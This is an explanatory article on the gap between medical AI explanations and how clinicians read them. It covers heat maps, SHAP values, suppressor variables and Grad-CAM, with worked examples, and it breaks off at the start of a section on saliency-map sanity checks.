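# The interpretability gap between AI explanations and how clinicians read them

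## What an AI explanation is and where the gap opens

Artificial intelligence (AI) models in medicine can produce a diagnosis, a risk score or an estimate of a fetus's age. Many also provide a picture, a list of numbers or a short text meant to explain the result to a clinician. The interpretability gap is the difference between what the model does and what this explanation shows, or what a clinician takes it to show. Clinicians remain responsible for the diagnosis, so an explanation that misleads them about the model can also mislead them about the patient.

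For example, a neural network, a model that learns its own image features from thousands of labelled examples, might analyse a chest X-ray and return the answer "pneumonia". Beside the answer, the software shows the X-ray with a heat map, a colour overlay marking the regions that some method scores as important to the output. The lower part of the left lung is red. A radiologist looks there, finds a hazy white area (an opacity, the usual sign of pneumonia on an X-ray) and concludes that the model detected the same opacity.

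Maybe it did, but the red patch also covers a stretch of rib, part of the heart's border and possibly a flaw in the image, and it would be just as red whichever of these had changed the model's output. Heat maps show where in the image the model is sensitive, but not what it is sensitive to, as *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out, so the radiologist supplied that interpretation.

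Model builders do this too. *Predicting COVID-19 Pneumonia Severity on Chest X-ray with Deep Learning* (2020) includes a heat map for an X-ray with no opacity in it. The map highlighted the heart and diaphragm, and the paper suggests that the model probably used them as a colour reference for deciding what counts as opaque. That guess is reasonable, but the map doesn't support it more than other guesses. In *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a study of a chest X-ray tool, a medical annotator says "I can't really ask the network", whereas a colleague can list his reasons for suspecting pneumonia and the annotator can agree or disagree with them.

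### The phrase

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) called this the interpretability gap of explainability methods, which "relies on humans to decide what a given explanation might mean" (quoted in Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). They preferred thorough validation of models to explanation.

Later writers have used the phrase in different ways. For Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, the gap is the reader's task of working out why a highlighted region matters, or exactly where in it the relevant feature lies. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with Ghassemi among its many authors, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use "interpretation gap" mainly for a mismatch between the explanation and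 the model's internal process. *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare* (2023) applies the concern beyond heat maps to LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score the influence of individual inputs. The phrase therefore covers both a problem with readers and a problem with methods. Keeping both under one name is practical because a clinician usually cannot tell which of them has occurred.

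### Kinds of explanation

The pneumonia heat map is a post-hoc explanation. A separate procedure computes it after training, for a model that was not designed for people to follow. An inherently interpretable model uses a calculation that a person can follow. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, gives linear regression and simple decision trees as examples. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that developers should build such models for high-stakes uses instead of trying to explain black boxes, whose workings are opaque to the people who rely on them.

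In at least one specialty, researchers have mostly used post-hoc methods rather than interpretable models. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2022 review of explainable AI for skin cancer, in which 27 of 29 studies on dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin) used post-hoc methods. Convenience seems to explain much of this, since these methods come ready-made in software libraries and need no expert annotations. The interpretable alternatives are also often somewhat less accurate.

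The line between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) presents a chest X-ray model that cuts the image into 64 squares, scores each one separately with the same neural network, and averages the scores to get its answer. A map of those scores shows exactly what the model averages, so it cannot misplace a square's contribution. But the way the network scores each square is as opaque as in any other neural network, and Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that the map does not identify which visual feature produced the score. Our radiologist could be certain that the lower left lung had counted towards "pneumonia" but would not know whether the opacity or the rib was responsible.

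Afroogh and colleagues are more critical of post-hoc methods. They argue that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explaining, so any post-hoc explanation must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. But a statement can leave most things out and still be accurate. For example, "covering this patch halves the pneumonia score" may be exactly true of a network that nobody understands, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

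Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output for one patient, as the pneumonia map does, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across a dataset or class of cases. Doctors who accept or reject advice case by case need local explanations. Both inherently interpretable systems in the skin cancer review offered only dataset-level analysis. Chanda and colleagues consider this well suited to quality control but unsuitable for judging a single lesion.

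Five kinds of explanation come up again and again in medicine, and they offer the reader rather different things:

- A heat map shows which regions of an image a method scores as important to the output. A pathologist can use one to notice that a tumour model may be responding to a tissue fold or a scanner artefact, a use that *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* recommends.
- SHAP values credit each input feature with a share of the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. The reader gets a ranked list of contributions (blood pressure so much, age so much), with the sign of each.
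- A counterfactual explanation presents a similar case for which the model gives a different answer, and so shows a change that would be enough to alter the output. For images, a generative model has to draw the altered picture, and Nicolson and colleagues warn that such models offer limited guarantees of a clinically meaningful result.
- A prototype comparison justifies the answer by showing training images, or parts of them, that resemble the new one. In the ultrasound system that Nicolson and colleagues tested, the explanation amounts to "this fetus is at 30 weeks because it looks like an earlier 30-week fetus", and the sonographer has to judge what the resemblance consists of.
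- A written explanation is a rationale in ordinary language that a model produces alongside its answer. It can name the opacity and describe its size and position, which a heat map cannot do, but the text is one more output of the model and need not describe how the model reached the diagnosis.

### Two ways for the gap to open

An explanation method can misrepresent the model, and a reader can infer more from a correct explanation than it supports. Günther and colleagues distinguish these two problems, noting that explanations often do not mean what people intuitively expect and that several popular methods provably carry little information about complicated models. In the pneumonia case, either problem can occur without the other.

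Suppose a model based its answer on the small metal "L" or "R" that radiographers place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the heat map colours the lower left lung. (Wienholt and colleagues cite an earlier pneumonia model that sometimes did rely on these markers.) Even a radiologist who takes the map to mean only "this region mattered to the output" will believe something false.

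*Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* shows how much an explanation map depends on the method used to make it. The paper presents fifteen maps of one model's response to one pneumonia X-ray. Several concentrate on the visible opacity in the lower lung, while others give substantial weight to normal anatomy and background. Some disagreement is expected because the fifteen methods assign credit by different rules, but the maps cannot all be good guides to what drove this one answer, and a clinician would normally see only one of them. The paper favours a map that falls neatly on the opacity, which suggests that the map looks right to a radiologist but does not show whether the model used the opacity.

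Now suppose the map is accurate. The model did respond to pixels in the lower left lung, but those pixels showed the edge of the heart. The radiologist sees the opacity next to it and assumes the model found that. Chanda and colleagues describe the same problem for melanoma, with a map that marks the lower left of a skin lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume the model used it. If the region also contains a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, the dermatologist cannot tell which one the model used. Readers notice that something is missing only when the region contains nothing of diagnostic interest. People assume the model relied on the feature they would have relied on, which Afroogh and colleagues call confirmation bias.

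This can happen even with a fully readable model. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes a rule-based model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and contained the rule "has asthma, therefore lower risk". The rule was part of the model's actual calculation, so it was an accurate explanation of the prediction. But a doctor who read it as a statement about disease would conclude that asthma protects people with pneumonia. More likely, hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the model had no variable recording this.

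People can also infer too much from counterfactual explanations, which Günther and colleagues illustrate with a bank loan. A 32-year-old applicant has $4,000 in her account, and the bank explains that she would have got the loan with $14,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money and is 34. But if the model's boundary between "yes" and "no" is irregular, a larger balance or a higher age can change the answer back to "no". The explanation is formally correct, but she can't tell from it whether the boundary is irregular. A doctor who learns that a lower blood pressure would have changed a patient's predicted outcome is in the same position.

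The two problems need different fixes. A better explanation method would help the radiologist with the false map but not the doctor misreading the asthma rule. Teaching doctors to read explanations cautiously would help that doctor but not the radiologist. An explanation can also avoid both problems and still be of little use. Afroogh and colleagues note that in mammography, a radiologist who has already found a breast lesion and must decide whether to biopsy it gains nothing from a map that highlights the lesion.

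### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Researchers judge AI explanations by three standards, which people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) add explanation correctness, which is how far the medical content of an explanation is true, whatever the model did. They had three radiologists rate the correctness of explanations of chest X-ray findings on a seven-point scale, and found that a model can give the right diagnosis with a poor explanation, or a wrong diagnosis with a good one.

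Wienholt and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how the standards differ. In an imaginary dataset, every X-ray with a fracture carries the marker "R" and every X-ray without one carries "L", and a model learns to read the marker and ignore the bones. Explanation method A always highlights the marker, which is perfectly faithful to the model but looks absurd to a radiologist. Method B highlights bones at random. Its highlights look more sensible, though they are unrelated to what the model does, and they score higher on a test of how often the highlight lands on the fracture because they sometimes hit one by chance. Adding a caption to each map introduces the standard of correctness. "The letter R indicates a fracture" is faithful but medically false. On an X-ray where the bone is broken, "The break in this bone indicates a fracture" is medically true and convincing, but wrong about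 the model.

The confusion occurs in careful work. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study of a language model that assigned neuroradiology scanning protocols, with heat maps highlighting words in each request. Deleting the highlighted words made the model perform much worse, so it did rely on them. Experts who reviewed the maps found that they often highlighted generic terms and missed clinically decisive ones. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the maps frequently misrepresented the model's reasoning. The deletion result suggests instead that the maps were fairly faithful and the model was using poor evidence.

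Plausibility is also by far the easiest of the three to assess, because it requires only clinicians and a rating scale. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated 100 heat maps from a chest X-ray model, all for images the model had classified correctly, at an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. Method B might also score fairly well on such a test. The reviewers noticed highlights on artefacts in 9% of the maps. These maps are arguably more informative, because either the model or the map has gone wrong and someone can investigate which. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, on an eye disease of premature babies, is more careful than most and labels its heat maps as plausibility aids that do not establish how the model reasons.

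*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, clearly distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, which it calls fidelity. It defines plausibility as agreement with what experts would mark. In its example, a map that highlights patient information printed in the background of a scan is implausible but may accurately reflect a flawed classifier. The paper recommends evaluating the two independently, but it can blur the distinction by also recommending that plausibility be tested first, because an explanation that fails that test may lack meaningful insight. It sets no pass marks, so the effect depends on how strictly a developer applies this order. Applied strictly to the fracture model, it would rule out method A before anyone had checked whether the method was faithful.

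## What can and cannot be inferred from a SHAP value

Readers of a heat map have to guess what a red patch means. A SHAP value seems much less ambiguous because it assigns a signed number to a named feature, such as age. The number is exact, but it measures something narrower than most readers have in mind.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the patient's features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output. For a model with d features, the SHAP value of feature j is

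φⱼ = Σ w(S) × [v(S with j added) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every possible set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The parts mean the following:

- v(S) is the model's average output when it has this patient's values for the features in S and other people's values for everything else. The software copies the missing values from people in a background dataset, runs the model on each of these hybrids and averages the results. If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the prediction for this patient.
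- The difference in square brackets is the change in that average when the patient's own value for feature j replaces the borrowed ones.
- The weight w(S) is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. With two features, the two differences count half each. With three, the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

It follows that the average prediction plus all of the patient's SHAP values equals the patient's prediction exactly.

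The hybrids need not resemble any real person. One might be a 30-year-old with someone else's forty-year smoking history, and the model's output for this impossible patient still counts toward the SHAP value. Other ways of filling in the missing values give different SHAP values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they fill in these values. The common "interventional" version borrows values from the whole background population. A "conditional" version borrows only from people who match the patient on the features already in S. Below, SHAP means the interventional version unless stated otherwise.

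### Three readings of −0.22

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor using a model trained on a public heart disease dataset. The patient is 43, and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. Günther and colleagues computed the SHAP values on the model's raw score, not on a probability, so −0.22 does not mean 22 percentage points. If the raw score is a log-odds, as is usual for this type of model, −0.22 multiplies the odds of disease by about 0.80. That would lower a 50% probability of disease to about 45%, or a 5% probability to about 4%.

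The doctor would probably also look at a dependence plot, which has one dot per patient, with age along the bottom and the SHAP value for age up the side. In this one, most patients near 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1, and the dots climb with age, reaching zero at about 53. The doctor may now conclude that:

- similar patients of about the same age have similar SHAP values for age;
- this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53;
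- predicted risk rises with age in general.

All three are claims about the model, not about heart disease, and the formula guarantees none of them.

The claim about similar patients requires a stable model, one whose output changes little when its inputs change little. SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, so if the prediction jumps between two similar patients, at least one SHAP value must jump too. Günther and colleagues show this with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, here 100 of unlimited depth. Among one patient and the 50 most similar ones, age had a positive SHAP value for some and a negative one for others, even when their ages were the same or nearly the same. Stability around the patient isn't quite enough, because SHAP values also depend on hybrids that may be very unlike the patient.

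The two claims about ageing require an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, such as f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure). In such a model, the SHAP value for age is f₁(age) minus its average, so everyone of the same age has the same SHAP value for age, and the dependence plot shows exactly how the model's output varies with age. Conversely, if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive.

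Günther and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a whole model to be additive, though it may be roughly additive among patients similar to the one in question. Their check is to measure how much a feature's SHAP values vary among those similar patients who share the same value of that feature. If the average variance is at most ε for each of the d features, some additive model matches the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and an average variance of 0.0001, for example, the error is at most 0.01.

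They also found a case where the plot misleads. In a model of 100 small trees, the SHAP values of one patient's neighbours rose with age. But when they raised this patient's age and changed nothing else, the model's score fell. Among neighbours with exercise-induced angina (chest pain on exertion), the SHAP value for angina ranged from 0.3 to 0.5, so that value depended on other features, perhaps including age.

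### A worked example

A toy model with two inputs shows how this can happen. Half the patients are young and half are old, and 20% of each group have angina.

| Patient | Predicted risk | SHAP value for age | SHAP value for angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no angina | 0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Old, no angina | 0.50 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| Young, angina | 0.70 | −0.02 | +0.36 |
| Old, angina | 0.50 | +0.02 | +0.12 |

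The average prediction is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.36.

For the young patient with angina, the SHAP value for age is the mean of two differences. If age is added first, the average output given only "young" is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, which is 0.14 below the overall average. If angina is added first, the average output is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.60, and adding "young" raises it by 0.10 to 0.70. The SHAP value is therefore (−0.14 + 0.10) / 2 = −0.02.

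For the old patient with angina, "old" alone gives an output of 0.50, which is 0.14 above the average. Adding "old" after angina lowers the output from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of −0.10. The SHAP value for "old" is the average of these two changes, (0.14 − 0.10) / 2 = +0.02.

Among patients with angina, the SHAP value for age rises from −0.02 to +0.02 while the predicted risk falls from 0.70 to 0.50. The explanation is still arithmetically correct because the SHAP value for angina drops from 0.36 to 0.12. The SHAP value for age rises because it also depends on predictions for the background population, even when the patient has angina. Most of that population has no angina, and for them age raises the predicted risk steeply.

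A dependence plot of all four groups would not show for whom the effect of age reverses. It would look reassuring, with every young patient below zero and every old patient above it. The only warning sign would be that patients of the same age have different values (−0.17 and −0.02 among the young), which cannot happen in an additive model.

The simplest way to find out how a model's prediction would change with a patient's age is to change the age in the input and run the model again. Günther and colleagues add the results of these reruns to the plot on their explanation cards. Even a rerun describes only the model, because it holds blood pressure and heart rate fixed, and these will change in a real patient who gets ten years older.

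### When an explanation rules anything out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study mathematically how much a doctor could learn from SHAP values without any such extra checks. Suppose the doctor knows in advance only that the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. The prediction for one patient rules out every tree that would have given that patient a different prediction, and the explanation then rules out every remaining tree that would have produced a different explanation. The researchers ask whether this last step restricts what the model might predict for anyone else.

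F_predict is the set of trees that agree with the prediction, and F_explain is the set that also agree with the explanation. For a random sample of n other people, the trees in F_predict can produce various combinations of predictions. The explanation is informative if there is a probability above zero that restricting the trees to F_explain rules out at least one of these combinations. It is uninformative if, with probability 1, every combination remains possible.

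This requirement is very weak, since an explanation passes if it excludes a single combination on rare samples. Failing it is therefore serious, and SHAP fails for decision trees of unlimited depth. The proof relies on the hybrids, because a patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the patient. If all features are continuous measurements, a randomly chosen person almost never shares one. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the n people in a separate compartment, too small to contain any of the hybrids, and give them any prediction. It can then adjust its output elsewhere to keep the average the same, which leaves the patient's explanation unchanged.

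Adding explanations for more patients doesn't help, because the tree can be constructed to fit any finite number of patients and their SHAP values in the same way.

SHAP also fails for additive models built from trees of unlimited depth, even though additivity helped with the dependence plot. In an additive model, the SHAP value for age at 43 is exactly the model's response at 43, but if that response can be arbitrarily jagged, the value can't be used to infer the response at 43 and a half. Additivity removes the influence of other features, but extending a result to neighbouring ages also requires stability. A doctor who wants to say what would happen to this patient at 53 therefore needs a model that is both additive and stable, or needs to rerun the model with the new age.

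SHAP values can be informative when the model is simpler. A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so once it has to match enough people, it has no spare leaves for preserving the SHAP values, and they become informative. The explanation-card paper shows that SHAP values are also informative if the provider guarantees that they stay within sufficiently narrow limits across a region around the patient.

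Other methods follow much the same pattern. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input is varied slightly, is uninformative for differentiable models in general but informative for those whose gradient can change only slowly. A counterfactual is informative for any of the model classes studied if it is guaranteed to be the nearest case with a different answer, because every nearer case must then share the patient's classification. But practical software searches for a close case without proving that it is the closest, and this weaker kind of counterfactual is uninformative for complex models.

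An explanation can be informative without being useful, and Günther and colleagues describe their criterion as necessary but not sufficient. In the angina model, with only four possible kinds of patient, SHAP values rule out many alternative models but can still leave the doctor's question unanswered.

### Two models, one explanation

Suppose a second model predicts 0.30 for young patients and 0.22 for old patients without angina, and 0.70 for young patients and 0.82 for old patients with it. The average prediction is again 0.36. For a young patient with angina, the average prediction is 0.38 if only age is known and 0.76 if only angina is known, so the SHAP value for age is [(0.38 − 0.36) + (0.70 − 0.76)] / 2 = −0.02. The value for angina is +0.36. Both models therefore give this patient the same prediction, average and SHAP values. Yet if the patient were old instead of young, the predicted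 risk would fall to 0.50 in the original model and rise to 0.82 in the second.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem applies to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the prediction minus the average. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

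Reading an explanation can be treated as running a diagnostic test on the model. For example, a reader might use the SHAP values alone to decide whether the output rises or falls as age increases slightly from 43. Sensitivity and specificity have their usual meanings, except that each is the worst case over all models in the class being considered. A theorem shows that specificity can be no higher than 1 minus sensitivity, so the test can do no better than a coin toss, which has 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

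The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value and that the background data include values outside this neighbourhood. Age qualifies, but a yes-or-no feature like angina does not, so the toy models illustrate the theorem without being instances of it. The theorem also assumes that the class of models includes ones that behave near the patient in any way the reader wants to test and follow simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this assumption. SHAP gives the right answer for linear models, which do not satisfy it.

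This result is easiest to understand in a model with age as its only input. In that model, completeness requires the SHAP value for age to equal the prediction minus the average prediction. A negative value means that the patient's predicted risk is below average, but predicted risk may be rising or falling with age at that point. Changing the model's output for 80-year-olds would change the average, and therefore the 43-year-old's SHAP value, even if predictions near age 43 stayed the same.

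A worst case might be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied averages. For a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the SHAP value disagreed with the direction of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether SHAP values could show which direction a feature pushed the output, or whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. In almost all of these tests, SHAP was close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but not on the image datasets.

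These experiments deserve some weight because nobody designed the networks to produce misleading SHAP values. But they used data on wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and shellfish, not patients. The direction test also treated a high SHAP value as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. People often use SHAP this way, and the results are a good reason to stop, but a doctor studying a full dependence plot has more information.

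### Credit for cancelling noise

A doctor who correctly understands how a model uses a feature can still draw the wrong conclusion about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will use age to work out whether a given reading is high for this patient. Age then improves the prediction even though it is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, because it suppresses noise in another feature.

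In an invented example of the effect, healthy young people have a blood pressure of 110, healthy old people have 130, and the disease adds 20. Half the people are old, and half of each age group is ill. The model's score is (blood pressure − 110) / 20, minus 1 if the patient is old. This gives 1 for every ill person and 0 for every healthy person, so the average score is 0.5.

| Patient | Blood pressure | Score | SHAP value for blood pressure | SHAP value for age |
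|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 110 | 0 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Young, ill | 130 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Old, healthy | 130 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Old, ill | 150 | 1 | +1 | −0.5 |

For the young patient who is ill, SHAP attributes the prediction entirely to age and not at all to blood pressure, even though the disease is equally common in young and old patients. A doctor might conclude that youth is a risk factor, or reject a perfect model for relying on something irrelevant.

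This model is linear, so it is both stable and additive, and all three readings of the dependence plot are true of it. If age goes up while blood pressure stays at 130, the score falls. The mistake is to conclude that the same is true of the disease. Readers could make the same mistake with the pneumonia model's asthma rule, but asthma was associated with survival in that model's data, whereas age and disease have no association here.

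The SHAP values here also depend on the version used, although both versions give age a nonzero value. The conditional version gives the young, ill patient +0.25 for age and +0.25 for blood pressure. It excludes young people with a blood pressure of 150, because the data contain none, whereas the interventional version includes their meaningless score of 2.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) work out the general case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In the simplest version, the measurement x₁ is the signal z plus noise η, and the suppressor x₂ is the noise alone. A model with weights 1 and −1 recovers the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = z. When the noise in the two features is only partly correlated, the SHAP value of x₂ in the best possible model is −αc(s₁/s₂)x₂, where c is the correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the noise in x₁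 and x₂, and α is a scaling constant. This value is zero for every patient only if c is zero. Looking only at the top-ranked features does not reliably exclude suppressors, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations also assign importance to the suppressor. Researchers often check faithfulness by removing or shuffling a feature and measuring how much worse the model performs, and these tests assign importance to the suppressor too. An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), argued that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the outcome. Several methods that use the statistics of the training data do assign the suppressor zero importance in the two-variable problem.

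If a SHAP explanation is meant to describe the model, it is correct to credit age, because the model would do worse without it. Deletion tests correctly detect that drop in performance. But Haufe and colleagues point out that people usually want to compare the explanation with medical knowledge, and for that purpose the credit is misleading. The same goes for the visible weights of an inherently interpretable model, such as a short linear formula.

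Requiring each feature to be related to the outcome on its own would be too strict, because some features are informative only in combination. If a disease occurs whenever a person has exactly one of two common mutations, either mutation may not predict it alone. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) therefore try to keep the credit for combinations while removing the misleading credit. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Average glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 129 suggests diabetes after a 10-gram breakfast but is normal after 110 grams. Carbohydrates therefore receive negative credit at high intakes, which wrongly suggests that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

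Their method treats the other features as if someone had set their values, rather than merely observed them, and in this example it gives breakfast no credit. It needs a diagram of what causes what, which is easy to draw for breakfast and glucose but much harder for the hundreds of entries in a hospital record. Martin and Haufe note that observational data alone are generally not enough to determine this diagram.

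Some clinical papers warn against using SHAP values to infer the effect of an intervention. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, on fertility treatment, states that a high SHAP value for embryo quality or a woman's age does not show that changing it would change the chance of a live birth. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* calls Shapley values a way of "quantifying causal effects", but it starts from an explicit causal model and adds that the values do not necessarily predict the result of treatment.

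### From a class of models to one model

The theorems show that SHAP values alone cannot justify certain conclusions when the reader knows only that the model belongs to a broad class. They establish less about any particular clinical model than their titles might suggest, and do not show that a given hospital's risk model is jagged or that its dependence plots are wrong. Besides the worst case, the class contains many smooth, nearly additive models, and training may well favour those.

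Every trained tree has some finite depth, so it belongs to one of the simple classes for which SHAP is informative, but the doctor does not know the depth limit. The positive results are also modest, since a tree of depth 20 can have about a million different outputs and an informative explanation may exclude very little.

Testing the model directly is often the better option. Bilodeau and colleagues show that rerunning a model enough times can answer questions about its local behaviour, provided its output cannot change arbitrarily fast. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether a model responds to a small change in any of ten features, with perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together, so a question about age alone needs far fewer. If the model takes a fraction of a second per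 patient, a developer could run either test without much difficulty, but a doctor in a clinic would need software to do it.

SHAP values can still be useful for finding leads to investigate. *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* reports that a fall-risk assessment ranked among the top predictors of heart attack, possibly because it stood in for old age and frailty. In the same project, a model for predicting future high blood pressure gave high SHAP values to some blood pressure drugs. Patients taking these drugs probably already had the condition but lacked the diagnosis code. After consulting clinicians, the team removed these patients and retrained the model, and its AUC (a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk) fell slightly, from 0.924 to 0.922. A misleading SHAP value would have wasted some of the team's time on checking records,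 which is a much smaller risk than using one to change a patient's treatment.

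## Computer tests of heat maps

Heat maps assign importance to areas of an image, rather than to named features as SHAP values do, and software has to compute them from a neural network's internal values. Researchers have tested heat maps in several ways, most often using ones produced by a method called Grad-CAM.

### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through layers of learned pattern detectors. Each detector, or channel, produces a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. The last of these layers often has hundreds of channels. Their patterns are complex, but the grid has become coarse. Grad-CAM usually works on this last layer, in four steps:

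1. Choose a label, such as pneumonia, and compute the gradient of its score y, here with respect to every number in every channel's grid instead of the model's inputs.
2. Average the gradients over all Z cells of a channel's grid. This gives channel k a single weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), where Aₖ(i, j) is the channel's value in row i and column j.
3. In each cell, multiply every channel's value by that channel's weight, add up the results and replace negative totals with zero: M(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ(i, j)).
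4. Rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1, enlarge the grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and colour it.

Each step in computing the heat map loses information. Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but a doctor would like to know what the model would do if the opacity were absent. Averaging the gradients discards where a channel mattered. Adding up the channels hides which pattern was responsible, so the map can't separate the opacity from the rib in front of it. Because negative totals become zero, a region that counted against pneumonia looks the same as one that made no difference. After rescaling, a weak response can be as red as a strong one.

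Enlarging the heat map hides how coarse its grid was, because the smooth colours suggest much finer detail. Kayser and colleagues used maps with a grid of 7 by 7 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be about 5 cm wide, which is larger than any lung nodule, since nodules are by definition no more than 3 cm across.

Averaging the gradients can do the most damage. Suppose the grid has just two cells, one over the lung and one over the heart, and the network has one channel:

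| | Lung | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Channel's value | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | +5 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score (value × gradient) | +5 | −3 |
| Grad-CAM (value × average gradient of 2) | 2 | 6 |

The lung raised the pneumonia score and the heart lowered it, but Grad-CAM colours the heart three times as strongly as the lung.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and showed examples from chest CT scans. Grad-CAM made it appear that a model had used the heart and body wall to detect lung abnormalities. Their method, HiResCAM, highlighted the lungs for the same model and scans. It multiplies each value by its own gradient, as in the third row of the table. If the network computes its score as one weighted sum of all the numbers in the last grid, the result is exactly each cell's contribution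 to that score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most methods in the Grad-CAM family still gave positive scores to places there.

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients does no harm in some networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, the latter used in many chest X-ray models. These two common designs average each channel over the whole grid before computing the score, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM. But the map is exact only for cells of the grid, and a cell in the last layer can respond to pixels well outside its own square of the image. MedicalPatchNet avoids this by scoring each square separately.

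### Following the model and finding the disease

A test of a heat map can measure its faithfulness, meaning whether it highlights what the model used, or its localisation, meaning whether it highlights the area a radiologist would point to. Localisation is much easier to measure because radiologists can outline that area for comparison, and nobody can produce an equivalent reference for faithfulness.

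Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, using networks for which HiResCAM is provably exact. Grad-CAM was less faithful, but its maps overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects (31.8% against 29.1% for one network and 29.4% against 28.9% for the other). For most kinds of object, crowd workers also judged Grad-CAM's maps to be more focused on the object. A developer who chose between the methods by overlap or by asking people would have picked the less faithful one. Draelos and Carin conclude that nobody should use overlap to measure faithfulness, since a faithful map can score badly, as it did for the hypothetical fracture model that relied on the marker.

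They add that only a proof can show whether a method is faithful to a type of model. That seems too strict, because such proofs cover only some networks and experiments can at least expose unfaithful maps.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a basic test of heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heat map each time. The weights hold everything the network has learned, so randomizing them should make the map look quite different from the original.

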